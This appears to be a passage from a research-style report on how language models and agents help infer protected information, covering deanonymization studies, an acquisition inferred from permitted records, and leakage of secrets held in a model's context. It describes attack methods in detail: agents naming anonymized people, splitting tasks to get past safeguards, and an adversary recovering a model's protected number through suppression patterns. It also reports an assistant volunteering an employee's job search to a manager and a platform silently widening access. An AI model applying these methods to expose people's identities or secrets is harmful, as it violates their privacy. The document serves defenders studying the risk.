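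Identifying people in anonymized data used to require specialized expertise, tailored algorithms and checking by hand. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show that agents (models that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine) reduce these requirements. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) likewise found that widely available tools and a few plain-language prompts make such identification easy.

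The user may not want the model to draw the inference. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search for "non-compete validity". It concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and puts this in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

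Qiao and colleagues set three conditions for this kind of risk: the conclusion is sensitive, no single source is enough to support it, and some combination of two or more sources is enough. The secret in their example belongs to the user, but an assistant could combine a company's records in the same way and volunteer a sensitive conclusion to someone who had asked for a summary.

### Knowledge that nobody can list but a defender can test

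Researchers have tried to list what a model knows by asking it for facts about one subject, then about everything those facts mention, and so on. One run on GPT-4o-mini collected 101 million statements before reaching a preset limit. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested whether the process ends by itself on narrow topics.

With GPT-4.1-mini and questions in English, every run on ancient Babylon, a television comedy and the German stock index finished, in about three hours or less on average. Runs on Babylon in Italian, German and French were still going after 96 hours, largely because the model kept generating slightly different names for things it had already covered. Three of the five other models tested also never finished.

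A list of what a model knows, obtained by prompting it, is incomplete even when the run finishes. Two runs on Babylon with identical settings shared only about a third of their entity names, although more of the names matched in meaning. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) call such a list a "lower bound" on the model's knowledge because the output depends on how the prompts are worded. They also note that a fixed set of test questions can reveal only knowledge that somebody thought to ask about.

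A defender who starts from a particular secret can ask more useful questions. Without alerting its staff, the company can ask a model what grade D pays. If the model repeatedly gives the right figure, the company should assume that users can get it too.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three small open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a classifier to judge candidate answers using the models' internal activity. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. A user who asked the same question would probably not get the correct answer either, but a different prompt or further training might bring it out.

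### Web search and stored memory

With web search, K<sub>m</sub> includes pages published this morning, so a test result can go out of date within a day. Tests without search also underestimate what a user can reach. *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations of model-based anonymization considered only attackers without web search.

An agent's web searches can also reveal private information to outsiders. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, study agents that combine private company documents with web searches. In their example, an agent searches twice for a retailer's online traffic growth in 2020. It then finds the figure, 15 percent, in a private document and uses it in a search about something else. Someone who sees only the searches, and has no access to the company's database, can work out that the retailer's traffic grew by 15 percent.

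Stored memory again makes the information available to a model differ between users. Suppose Ames asks an assistant for help with a payslip in January, and the assistant stores the figure. When Bello's rank appears in a document in June, the assistant can combine it with the stored figure, even if Ames has forgotten the conversation. A defender who tests a copy of the model without that memory will not find this inference.

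*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) argues that limiting what a system sees can't fully determine what it may infer from the rest. It proposes controls on the inferences themselves that would let people see the evidence behind a claim about them, correct the claim, or decide who receives it. These controls would help the employee in the expense report example, but they would not stop Ames from using a claim about Bello's salary unless Bello or the company controlled that claim.

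### An acquisition inferred from permitted records

Suppose a company secretly plans to buy a smaller competitor. The plan is HIGH, but everyone in the finance department can read three kinds of LOW record:

- Travel records show lawyers and accountants making repeated trips to the town where the competitor has its head office.
- Purchase orders show that the company has hired a valuation firm and rented a virtual data room, a secure website where the parties to a deal share documents.
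- Calendar entries show weekly meetings between the finance director and the head of legal under a code name.

The following numbers are illustrative. Before reading the records, a user thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an acquisition, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose the travel pattern is 4 times as likely if the company is planning an acquisition as if it isn't, the purchase orders 5 times and the meetings 3 times. If these likelihood ratios are independent, the user can multiply them:

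$$\frac{1}{99} \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 = \frac{60}{99}$$

Odds of 60 to 99 are a probability of 60/159, or about 38 percent. How far a user gets depends on which signs they can interpret:

| Signs the user can interpret | Probability of an acquisition |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Travel | 4% |
| Travel and purchase orders | 17% |
| All three, perhaps with a model's help | 38% |

A user who has never heard of a data room treats the order like any other, and the estimate of someone who doesn't know what any of the signs mean stays at 1 percent. All these users have the same records and permissions, but a model that recognizes the signs can raise any of their estimates to 38 percent.

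This is far from proof, so a controller that looks only for conclusions that are certain would not flag it. But it might be enough for an employee to buy the competitor's shares or tip off a rival bidder. According to Al Ameen, competitors and short sellers now use language models to infer facts about organizations, including pending acquisitions.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the weekly meetings exist only to plan the trips, they are not independent evidence and the probability stays near 17 percent. If the company often travels, hires valuers and holds such meetings for other reasons, each ratio might be 2, which gives about 7 percent. A model that overestimates the ratios would make its user too confident.

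The user's own knowledge still affects the inference. Suppose Faro has heard that the competitor's founder wants to retire, and this is 5 times as likely if there is a deal as if there isn't. Adding it to the other signs raises the probability of a deal to about 75 percent. If the company tested a model on the records alone, it would not learn that Faro could reach this estimate.

### Three ways to bring the model and the records together

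Who can stop such an inference depends on where the model runs and what it can read.

| Arrangement | Where the inference happens | Who could block it | Whether refusal by the company's assistant helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user pastes permitted documents into an outside model | Outside the company's systems | The user, the model's provider, or the company if it can prevent copying | No, because the assistant takes no part |
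| A company assistant reads only what the user may read | Inside the company's systems | The company | Only if the user can't or won't take the documents to another model |
| A company assistant reads more than the user may | Inside the company's systems | The company, best of all before the assistant reads the documents | Yes, because the user doesn't have the restricted documents |

With an outside model, the main barrier is often a rule for users. The UK government tells civil servants never to enter anything that is classified or sensitive, or that "reveals the intent of government", into such tools. But no single trip in the acquisition example is sensitive. To apply the rule to the whole set, a user would have to recognize what the records reveal together, and the users who most need the model can't do that.

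The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* adds that public and internal tools may look alike, and a public tool may share users' input with its provider. The provider could make its model refuse to infer the company's secrets, but it has no list of them. Li also found that attackers can get past existing safeguards by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. A user who runs an open model on a private computer avoids the provider.

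Microsoft says its 365 Copilot reads only what the user may read, with access "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions". This is ordinary access control, which has always left users able to infer restricted information from what they may read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for systems that retrieve documents for a model, notes that even if a system prevents all unauthorized retrieval, the owner learns nothing from that about what happens when the user is authorized. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025), a test of company assistants, warns that filtering out confidential documents is not enough, because models can infer restricted information from context.

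Output labels also fail to protect sensitive inferences. When Copilot creates new content from several sources, Microsoft applies the highest classification label found on any of them. If the travel records, purchase orders and calendar entries are all labeled LOW, a summary concluding that an acquisition is likely will be labeled LOW too.

An assistant may also draw on more documents than the user would have opened. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* points out that people who change jobs may keep access they no longer need. They may not realize they still have it, but Copilot will use it.

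In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), Krti Tallam of Kamiwaza AI asks whether a user who may read each of several sources may also see a result that an AI system has combined from them. Tallam calls this problem "genuinely unsolved in the general case". Tallam's partial remedies are to record which sources contributed to a result, track how each step depends on earlier ones, and forbid certain combinations. For example, a company could stop its assistant from combining travel records with purchase orders. But someone would have to know in advance that the combination is revealing, and the ban would also hinder an auditor who checks trips against invoices.

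If this assistant refuses to discuss a possible acquisition, a determined user can copy the records into another model and ask there. The refusal still stops the assistant from volunteering the conclusion to someone who wasn't looking for it, and the company can log the request. Refusing works better if users can view records but not export them, or if there are so many records that only the assistant can search them all. Like a censor, the assistant must also refuse such questions when there is no deal, so that a refusal doesn't reveal one.

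An assistant can accidentally read more than its user is allowed to. In a chat with several people, it might retrieve a document that only one of them is allowed to read, then show everyone an answer based on it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the system must check every participant's permissions with fixed rules. Tallam reports a different failure, in which a working platform silently continued with wider access when it could not tie a user's session to one workspace. The engineers changed it so that the request fails instead.

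Refusal can come too late in this arrangement. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) describes an agent that opens protected bank details for a payment, then discovers that the recipient has failed verification and correctly refuses to pay, after the unauthorized access has happened. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that a secret in a model's context can affect its ordinary answers even when the model refuses to state it. The company is therefore safer keeping the acquisition file away from the assistant than telling the assistant not to reveal it.

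Training an assistant on internal documents creates a similar risk, because K<sub>m</sub> may then contain HIGH facts regardless of what the assistant retrieves. If the user can read the three kinds of LOW record, protecting the acquisition file does not prevent the inference from those records.

### How much worse the problem becomes

Many data owners have relied, often without realizing it, on users not knowing enough to interpret what they read. A company may let hundreds of people read purchase orders because few of them could recognize the signs of a deal. Language models remove much of that protection, in every field, when the missing knowledge is public. Trying an inference now takes a few minutes, so someone who is merely curious may draw one that once required a trained analyst. An assistant may also draw the inference for a user who wasn't trying to.

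But a defender who assumed that users know everything public may have little to change. If the assumed knowledge K⁺ contains both K<sub>u</sub> and K<sub>m</sub>, a release that passed the check against K⁺ is still safe under ordinary logical deduction. The defender of a military system built to withstand professional analysts is closer to this position than the defender of an office database, although few owners would be willing or able to withhold so much.

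Private knowledge, such as what is on Ames's payslip, is as hard to discover as before. Ames could work out Bello's salary without a model, so many of the channels that worried researchers in the 1990s were already open. A model also does not make inference decidable, because it is an algorithm.

Models also make mistakes. Giordano and colleagues report that GPT-6-Luna placed the wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near its base instead of at its top. Errors of interpretation matter more here. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. In one task, a manager must plan for a difficult employee who is hoarding knowledge about critical systems. The warning signs are all in the file, but a model can still misread the situation because standard advice presents a performance improvement plan as a way to help the employee. A model summarizing travel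 records might overlook the acquisition in the same way. A user who asks whether the records suggest an acquisition supplies the missing hint.

The main benefit for the defender is being able to test what someone could infer by combining its records with public knowledge. Before the company decides who may read the three kinds of record, it can give them to a model and find out that they point to an acquisition. But the defender has to test many combinations of records, while an attacker needs only one that works.

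Language models do not strengthen the impossibility argument, which already allowed for a user who might know anything. They matter more for releases that nobody could certify as safe but that were harmless in practice because their readers could not interpret them. Owners who relied on that inability are likely to be much worse off. The effect is much smaller where readers were already experts or where the fact needed for the inference is private.

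## Measurements of how much a model's knowledge adds

The precautions an owner needs depend on how much of a model's help comes from its training, from reasoning about the text it receives, and from web search. Turning off web search, for instance, doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Most experiments that help separate these contributions ask a model to identify a person or guess details about them, because researchers can check the answers.

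### Personal details from Reddit posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine models could infer eight details about each user, including age, location, occupation and income, from the comments on 520 Reddit profiles. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this kind of turn. The link between the phrase and the city came from the model's training.

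GPT-4 did best. Without web search, its first guess was right for 85.5 percent of 1,066 details, and one of its first three was right for 95.2 percent. It was also about 240 times as fast as the people in the study and cost about a hundredth as much.

Those people were the researchers, who spent about 112 hours working out the same details by hand. They could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. Their answers also served as the answer key, so the test measured how often GPT-4 agreed with them and could not have shown GPT-4 doing better than they did.

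The researchers also rated how hard each detail was to infer. Details at level 3 took more reasoning, while those at level 4 often required a web search but less reasoning. In one comparison, GPT-4 got 77.9 percent right at level 3 and 84.2 percent at level 4. Knowledge from training could apparently replace many of the searches that a person needed. (The team checked whether GPT-4 had memorized the comments themselves and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.)

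GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are out of date. Researchers have since moved on to the harder task of naming the person.

### With and without web search

*AgentDoxx* consists of 822 model-written interviews about using AI at work, based on public facts about real people. These people had answered questions on Reddit's r/IAmA forum and linked to pages about themselves. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers from the interviews, then asked models to name each interviewee. They blocked search results from r/IAmA.

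Four models took the test with and without search. Without search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash named the right person in 15 to 28 percent of interviews, and the older GPT-4.1 Mini did so in 2.8 percent. With search, the five best of the 15 configurations, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3 percent of interviews.

Even with search, these two models often had the right name in mind before they found it. The researchers checked whether the name appeared first in a model's own query or in the search results. They then reran the same interviews without search:

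| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the model searched for the name before reading it in a result | 22.4% of interviews | 20.9% of interviews |
| Share of these still right without search | 81% | 80% |
| Right, and the name appeared in a result first | 19.1% of interviews | 20.8% of interviews |
| Share of these still right without search | 25% | 18% |

Across the two groups, Kimi K3 still makes about 55 percent of its identifications without search, and GLM-5.3 Flash still makes about 49 percent. An owner who considered only what users can find on the Web would miss roughly half of the risk from these models.

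The part that remains still mixes knowledge from training with reasoning about the interview. Some of that knowledge may come from the r/IAmA posts, which the researchers could block in search results but not remove from the models' training data.

The interviewees were also unusually easy to identify, because they all had public pages about themselves. They included 128 journalists and 121 filmmakers. Professors were the easiest to identify. On average across configurations, models confidently and correctly named 51 percent of them, compared with 6 percent of actors, whose credits overlap with those of many colleagues.

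The same team also tried 1,250 real interviews with professionals, which the AI company Anthropic had published without names. They accepted a match only if a model named the same person in at least three of four runs, and 43 interviews, or 3.4 percent, passed. This isn't an accuracy score, because nobody outside Anthropic has the true names. The team also used a different model here. Still, the gap between 3.4 and 48 percent suggests that the result depends a lot on who the subjects are.

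In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a web-searching agent descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost one to four dollars. The researchers didn't run the agent without search, and they acknowledge that they can't easily separate the model's contribution from the search engine's.

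### More reasoning about the same text

A test of reasoning is cleaner when a model's general knowledge helps little with the data. Ko and colleagues used ratings that Netflix released in 2006 under anonymous user numbers. In 2008, researchers showed that someone who knew a few of a customer's ratings and their rough dates could often find that customer's full record.

Ko and colleagues gave an agent 1,000 anonymous histories and a few ratings from one of them. They changed about half of those ratings by one star, moved the dates by up to 21 days, and replaced the film titles with numbers. The agent could write and run programs but had no web access.

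With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right history 79.2 percent of the time. The 2008 method, which experts had designed for this task, found it 56.0 to 60.2 percent of the time, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse, at 53.3 percent, because it often did not narrow the candidates to one. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the 2008 method were both right about 99 percent of the time, so GPT-5's advantage was large only when there were few ratings.

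In other experiments, researchers ran the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts in a pool of about 89,000. For each profile, a program listed the 100 accounts with the most similar descriptions. One model then picked an account, and GPT-5.2 checked the choice with either low or high reasoning effort. Lermen and colleagues ran a similar test on Reddit users who discussed films in different forums.

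These researchers reported recall, the share of people the method matched correctly, at a fixed precision, which is the share of its proposed matches that were right. In *AgentDoxx*, the figures are simply the share of interviewees a model named:

| Test | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | 55.0% | 54.2% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | 36.0% | 45.1% |
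| Reddit film forums, 90% precision | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Reddit film forums, 99% precision | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| *AgentDoxx*, GPT-5 Mini with search | 24.8% | 38.7% |
| *AgentDoxx*, GPT-5.6 Terra with search | 38.9% | 48.1% |

In the LinkedIn test, extra reasoning helped only when the attacker could tolerate very few mistakes. The similarity program alone reached 4.4 percent at 99 percent precision, so most of the improvement came from having a model compare the candidates rather than from the extra reasoning.

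The gains in *AgentDoxx* came from better searching as well as from reasoning about the interview. At higher effort, the right name appeared in GPT-5 Mini's search results for 43.1 percent of interviews, up from 26.6 percent at lower effort.

Reasoning can also bring out knowledge from training. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) collected facts that a model had written down while reasoning, and filtered out any that restated the question or contained the answer. It then gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning turned off, to see how much they helped. A model that reasons for longer may also remember more. This complicates an argument by Lermen and colleagues, who take the gains from extra reasoning as some evidence that their models weren't just remembering posts from training.

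A model may identify someone even when the user hasn't asked it to. In another test, Ko and colleagues gave models an anonymous source and a named one with overlapping details. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases when asked for ordinary analysis. GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 cases when explicitly asked to identify someone.

### Invented companies and their public records

The experiments so far are about people, but many secrets in a multilevel database are about organizations. Al Ameen's invented companies, which appeared earlier as a test of edits, also test how well a model reads the records it is given. No model could have learned about these companies in training or found them on the Web, so a correct answer had to come from the records, general knowledge of how businesses work, or luck.

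Four models each received all of a company's public records and 128 questions about its private affairs. Across the 16 companies, 1,842 questions had an answer that Al Ameen could score. Al Ameen then added 64 articles and interviews that stated 363 of the answers in ordinary prose, and repeated the test:

| Model | Questions answered | Correct | Share of answers correct | Correct after adding the articles |
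|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 55 | 56% | 254 |
| Gemma 4 | 307 | 148 | 48% | 351 |
| Llama 3.1 | 345 | 185 | 54% | 440 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 508 | 212 | 42% | 445 |

A program that gave the most common answer to each question, without reading anything, got 479 right. This shows that the models could infer little about these companies from general business knowledge where the records didn't give the answer. It doesn't show that they read badly, because they had instructions to leave a question open when the evidence was insufficient. Adding the articles gave every model at least about 200 more correct answers, so what the owner released mattered much more than which model read it.

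The questions that no model attempted included which company a firm planned to buy and when it would sign the deal. This is somewhat reassuring for an owner with a planned acquisition, but the models saw only public records, not the internal ones that employees can read.

Guessing works better for questions about people than for questions about companies. Al Ameen also invented 16 individuals, and the most common answer was fully correct for 52.7 percent of the questions about them, compared with 26 percent for companies. A high score on questions about people may therefore reflect their records less than it seems to.

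### Recovering a fact from scattered hints

A model's owner might try to keep it from learning a fact by deleting every training document that states the fact. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model can still work out such a fact when each training document contains only a small hint.

In one task, the hidden fact is which city a label stands for. The researchers started with GPT-3.5, which already knew ordinary geography, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples that referred to Paris only by a label such as "City 50337". Each example gave the distance or direction between City 50337 and a known city, such as a distance of about 16,900 km from Sydney.

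The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from Paris, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. The researchers also added small errors to the distances, in case the model had memorized the exact figures.

A single distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another city gives a second circle, which normally crosses the first at two points at most, and a third distance usually identifies the right point. If the distances are inexact, a solver has to combine many of them. The researchers trained the model on 5,045 examples for each of five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and repeated the training ten times with different labels.

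They then asked the models kinds of questions that had not appeared in the examples. The prompts contained no distances, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56 percent of the time on average. When asked to pick a typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighboring countries, they gave the right dish a probability of 57 percent. The examples never mentioned food, so a model had to connect the label with a place and then use its existing knowledge of that place.

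When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt, without the extra training, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. The trained version had apparently combined the hints during training, not while answering. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models. On a harder task, where the hidden fact was a mixture of two mathematical functions, GPT-3.5 beat chance but did poorly. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

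The experiment shows that a model can learn a fact that no training document states. It does not show how often this happens with ordinary documents, which are messier than thousands of distances to the same place, and it did not involve deleting a fact from a model's original training. The nearest practical case involves a code name. Suppose a company trains an assistant on its internal files after deleting every file that says which competitor "Project Heron" concerns. The remaining files mention train times, a hotel and a local law firm. The assistant might learn to connect the project with the competitor, even though a search of the training files for the two names together would find nothing.

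Later research has found other ways models go beyond what their training examples state. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models trained to choose risky options could sometimes report "I am risky". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about later examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then behaved more generally as if it lived in the 19th century. These effects concern a model's behavior more than deleted facts, but they make it harder to predict what a model will learn from a given set of documents.

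### Secrets that affect harmless-looking answers

An assistant's answers are also releases, and they can reveal information about documents the user can't read. A careful reader could sometimes see the leak. In one part of *AgentDoxx*, the researchers instructed models not to identify anyone. Of the 989 responses that named nobody, 58 percent still described the person in detail. One response described a research fellow in biochemical engineering with an unusual type of lectureship at two named institutions.

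Fairoze and colleagues study leaks that a reader would not see. They define a predicate inference game, where a predicate is a yes-or-no property of the hidden context, such as whether an assistant's stored memories mention a pregnancy:

1. A challenger picks a model and a context.
2. The adversary sends a number of permitted prompts and reads the replies.
3. The adversary guesses whether the property is true of the context, and wins if the guess is right.

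The adversary knows which model they are attacking and what kinds of context are likely. They can experiment with the same model beforehand, but they see only the text it produces. They don't know the secret or the exact confidentiality instruction. If the secret is a number, they must know how many digits it has.

To prepare, the adversary puts secrets they chose into the model's context, collects its replies to harmless requests, and trains a smaller model to work out the secret from the replies. This gives them outside knowledge about how the model behaves. Because millions of people use the same few models, the adversary can prepare once and then attack many users.

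Fairoze and colleagues tested eight models that had been told to keep a random number secret. All eight refused to reveal it when asked directly. With the best combination of prompts and methods, the adversary still recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, where a blind guess is right once in 10,000 tries, the adversary recovered 82 percent from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44 percent from Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast revealed nothing about secrets of that length.

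The likely cause is that models avoid writing the number they are protecting. Fairoze and colleagues call this suppression, and for a secret of *N* digits they measure it as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

Here P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the *N*-digit numbers the model writes. The measure is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if the secret appears as often as chance would predict. Suppose a model writes 1,000 two-digit numbers, choosing evenly among the hundred from 00 to 99, but never writes 47. The probability that chance alone would leave out 47 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so an observer can be fairly sure that 47 is the secret. (Real models don't choose evenly, which is why the adversary first has to learn their habits.)

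The only number in the context that leaked was the one the model had to protect. Stronger instructions could also increase the leakage. The adversary identified 5.4 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's secret digits under a terse instruction, which is no better than guessing, and 64.3 percent under a long and emphatic policy. The model's silence depended on what it was hiding, which is also the weakness of a censor that refuses only when the true answer is secret.

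Prompts asking for lists of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended prompts leaked almost nothing. The results for stored memories were much weaker. Fairoze and colleagues took 15 memories from one user's profile, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of them, and asked it to carry out routine tasks. The adversary then tried to tell from the replies whether a particular memory had been in the selection. It detected 63.8 percent of the memories that were present but raised a false alarm for 31.9 percent of those that were absent.

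A positive result is therefore twice as likely when the memory is present. If an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a user's memories mention a pregnancy, a positive result raises that estimate to about 18 percent. This is far from proof, but an observer who can repeat the test on many replies might learn more.

### Confident mistakes

Models also draw wrong conclusions, and they differ in how often they guess. In Al Ameen's first test, Mistral Medium 3.5 answered about five times as many questions as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but a smaller share of its answers were correct.

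An answer can quote the records accurately and still be wrong. For 359 of Al Ameen's questions, such as whether a company had an acquisition pending, the true answer was no. On these questions, Mistral Medium 3.5 attached genuine quotations to 40 wrong answers and 32 right ones. In a second check, of correct answers across all the questions, the quotation established the answer in 65 percent of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 27 percent for Mistral and 3 percent for Llama 3.1.

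An attacker can sometimes filter out mistakes by asking the model how confident it is. For six of the configurations with search in *AgentDoxx*, only 18 to 45 percent of the names they proposed were right, but 89 to 97 percent of those they marked as high or very high confidence were. Confident answers from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash were about as reliable without search, because these models marked far fewer names as confident. But DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers were right 99 percent of the time with search and 55 percent without it, so an attacker can't assume that a confidence label means the same thing in every setting.

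Accuracy also depends on how many of the people under investigation the attacker could possibly find. Lermen and colleagues express this with a formula. Let π be the share of targets who have a match in the attacker's pool. TPR is the share of those targets whom the attacker matches correctly, and FMR the share whom the attacker matches with the wrong person. FPIR is the share of the remaining targets, who have no match, for whom the attacker names someone anyway. Then

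$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + \pi \cdot \text{FMR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPIR}}$$

Suppose these three rates are 50, 5 and 2 percent. If every target has a match, 91 percent of the names are right. If only one target in a hundred has a match, 20 percent of the names are right, because most of them belong to people who have nothing to do with the text. An attacker can reduce these errors by naming fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one version of their method could identify at least 9 percent of the targets who have a match, at 90 percent precision, even if only one target in 10,000 has one.

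An attacker's mistakes give a secret some protection, since a rival who receives ten false reports of an acquisition for each true one may ignore them all. But a false report can also do damage. Suppose a model tells investors that a company is about to buy a competitor when the company has no such plan. Like a censor, the company has to refuse comment whether or not a rumor is true, so it can't correct the investors' false belief.

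A wrong answer may not protect the person it names. In *AgentDoxx*, models sometimes had the right name in their search results but still failed to identify the interviewee. In 81.6 percent of these cases, they named a specific wrong person. Suppose an employee criticizes a manager in an anonymous interview and a model attributes the criticism to Faro, who was never interviewed. Removing identifying details from the interview more thoroughly might not help Faro, because those details aren't about Faro. Faro may also be unable to disprove the claim without revealing where they were or what they were working on.

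Planting false details can cause the same harm, because a detail that misleads an attacker may lead them to someone else. *AgentDoxx* replaced true details with plausible false ones in 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved. Average accuracy fell from 75.1 to 34.2 percent, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

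### The comparison that is missing

None of these success rates is itself the risk that a model adds. That risk is the difference the model makes to someone who already has other tools:

$$\text{Added risk} = P(\text{success with search and a model}) - P(\text{success with search alone})$$

The best configurations in *AgentDoxx* named about 48 percent of interviewees, but nobody gave the same interviews to people with a search engine and an afternoon to work. If those people would have named 45 percent, the model adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of success and mainly saves time, but if they would have named 10 percent, it adds about 38 points.

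The other experiments also lack this baseline. Staab and colleagues treated people's answers as the correct ones, and Ko and colleagues compared agents with an algorithm. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours, but they didn't time an investigator.

The evidence that models lower the cost is stronger. At a few dollars per person, an attacker can investigate thousands of people whom nobody would have paid a human to investigate. This could expose many more secrets even if the model were no better than a human investigator at any single case.

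The most useful experiment for inference control would use internal records. Researchers could invent a company with a secret plan and hire people to play its employees, giving each the same LOW records but different private knowledge. Some would work alone, some with a search engine, some with a model that can't search, and some with both. Other groups would receive records from a similar company with no secret plan, so the researchers could count false alarms. Comparing the groups would show how much the model's knowledge and reasoning add to a search engine, and whether they help someone like Diaz more than someone like Ames.

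Until someone runs such a test, the measurements are evidence of a large added risk mainly where the facts needed are public and the target has a long public record. They give much less reason to expect a model to uncover a plan that has left few signs in the records. They don't measure how many employees could infer a secret from the internal records they are allowed to read.
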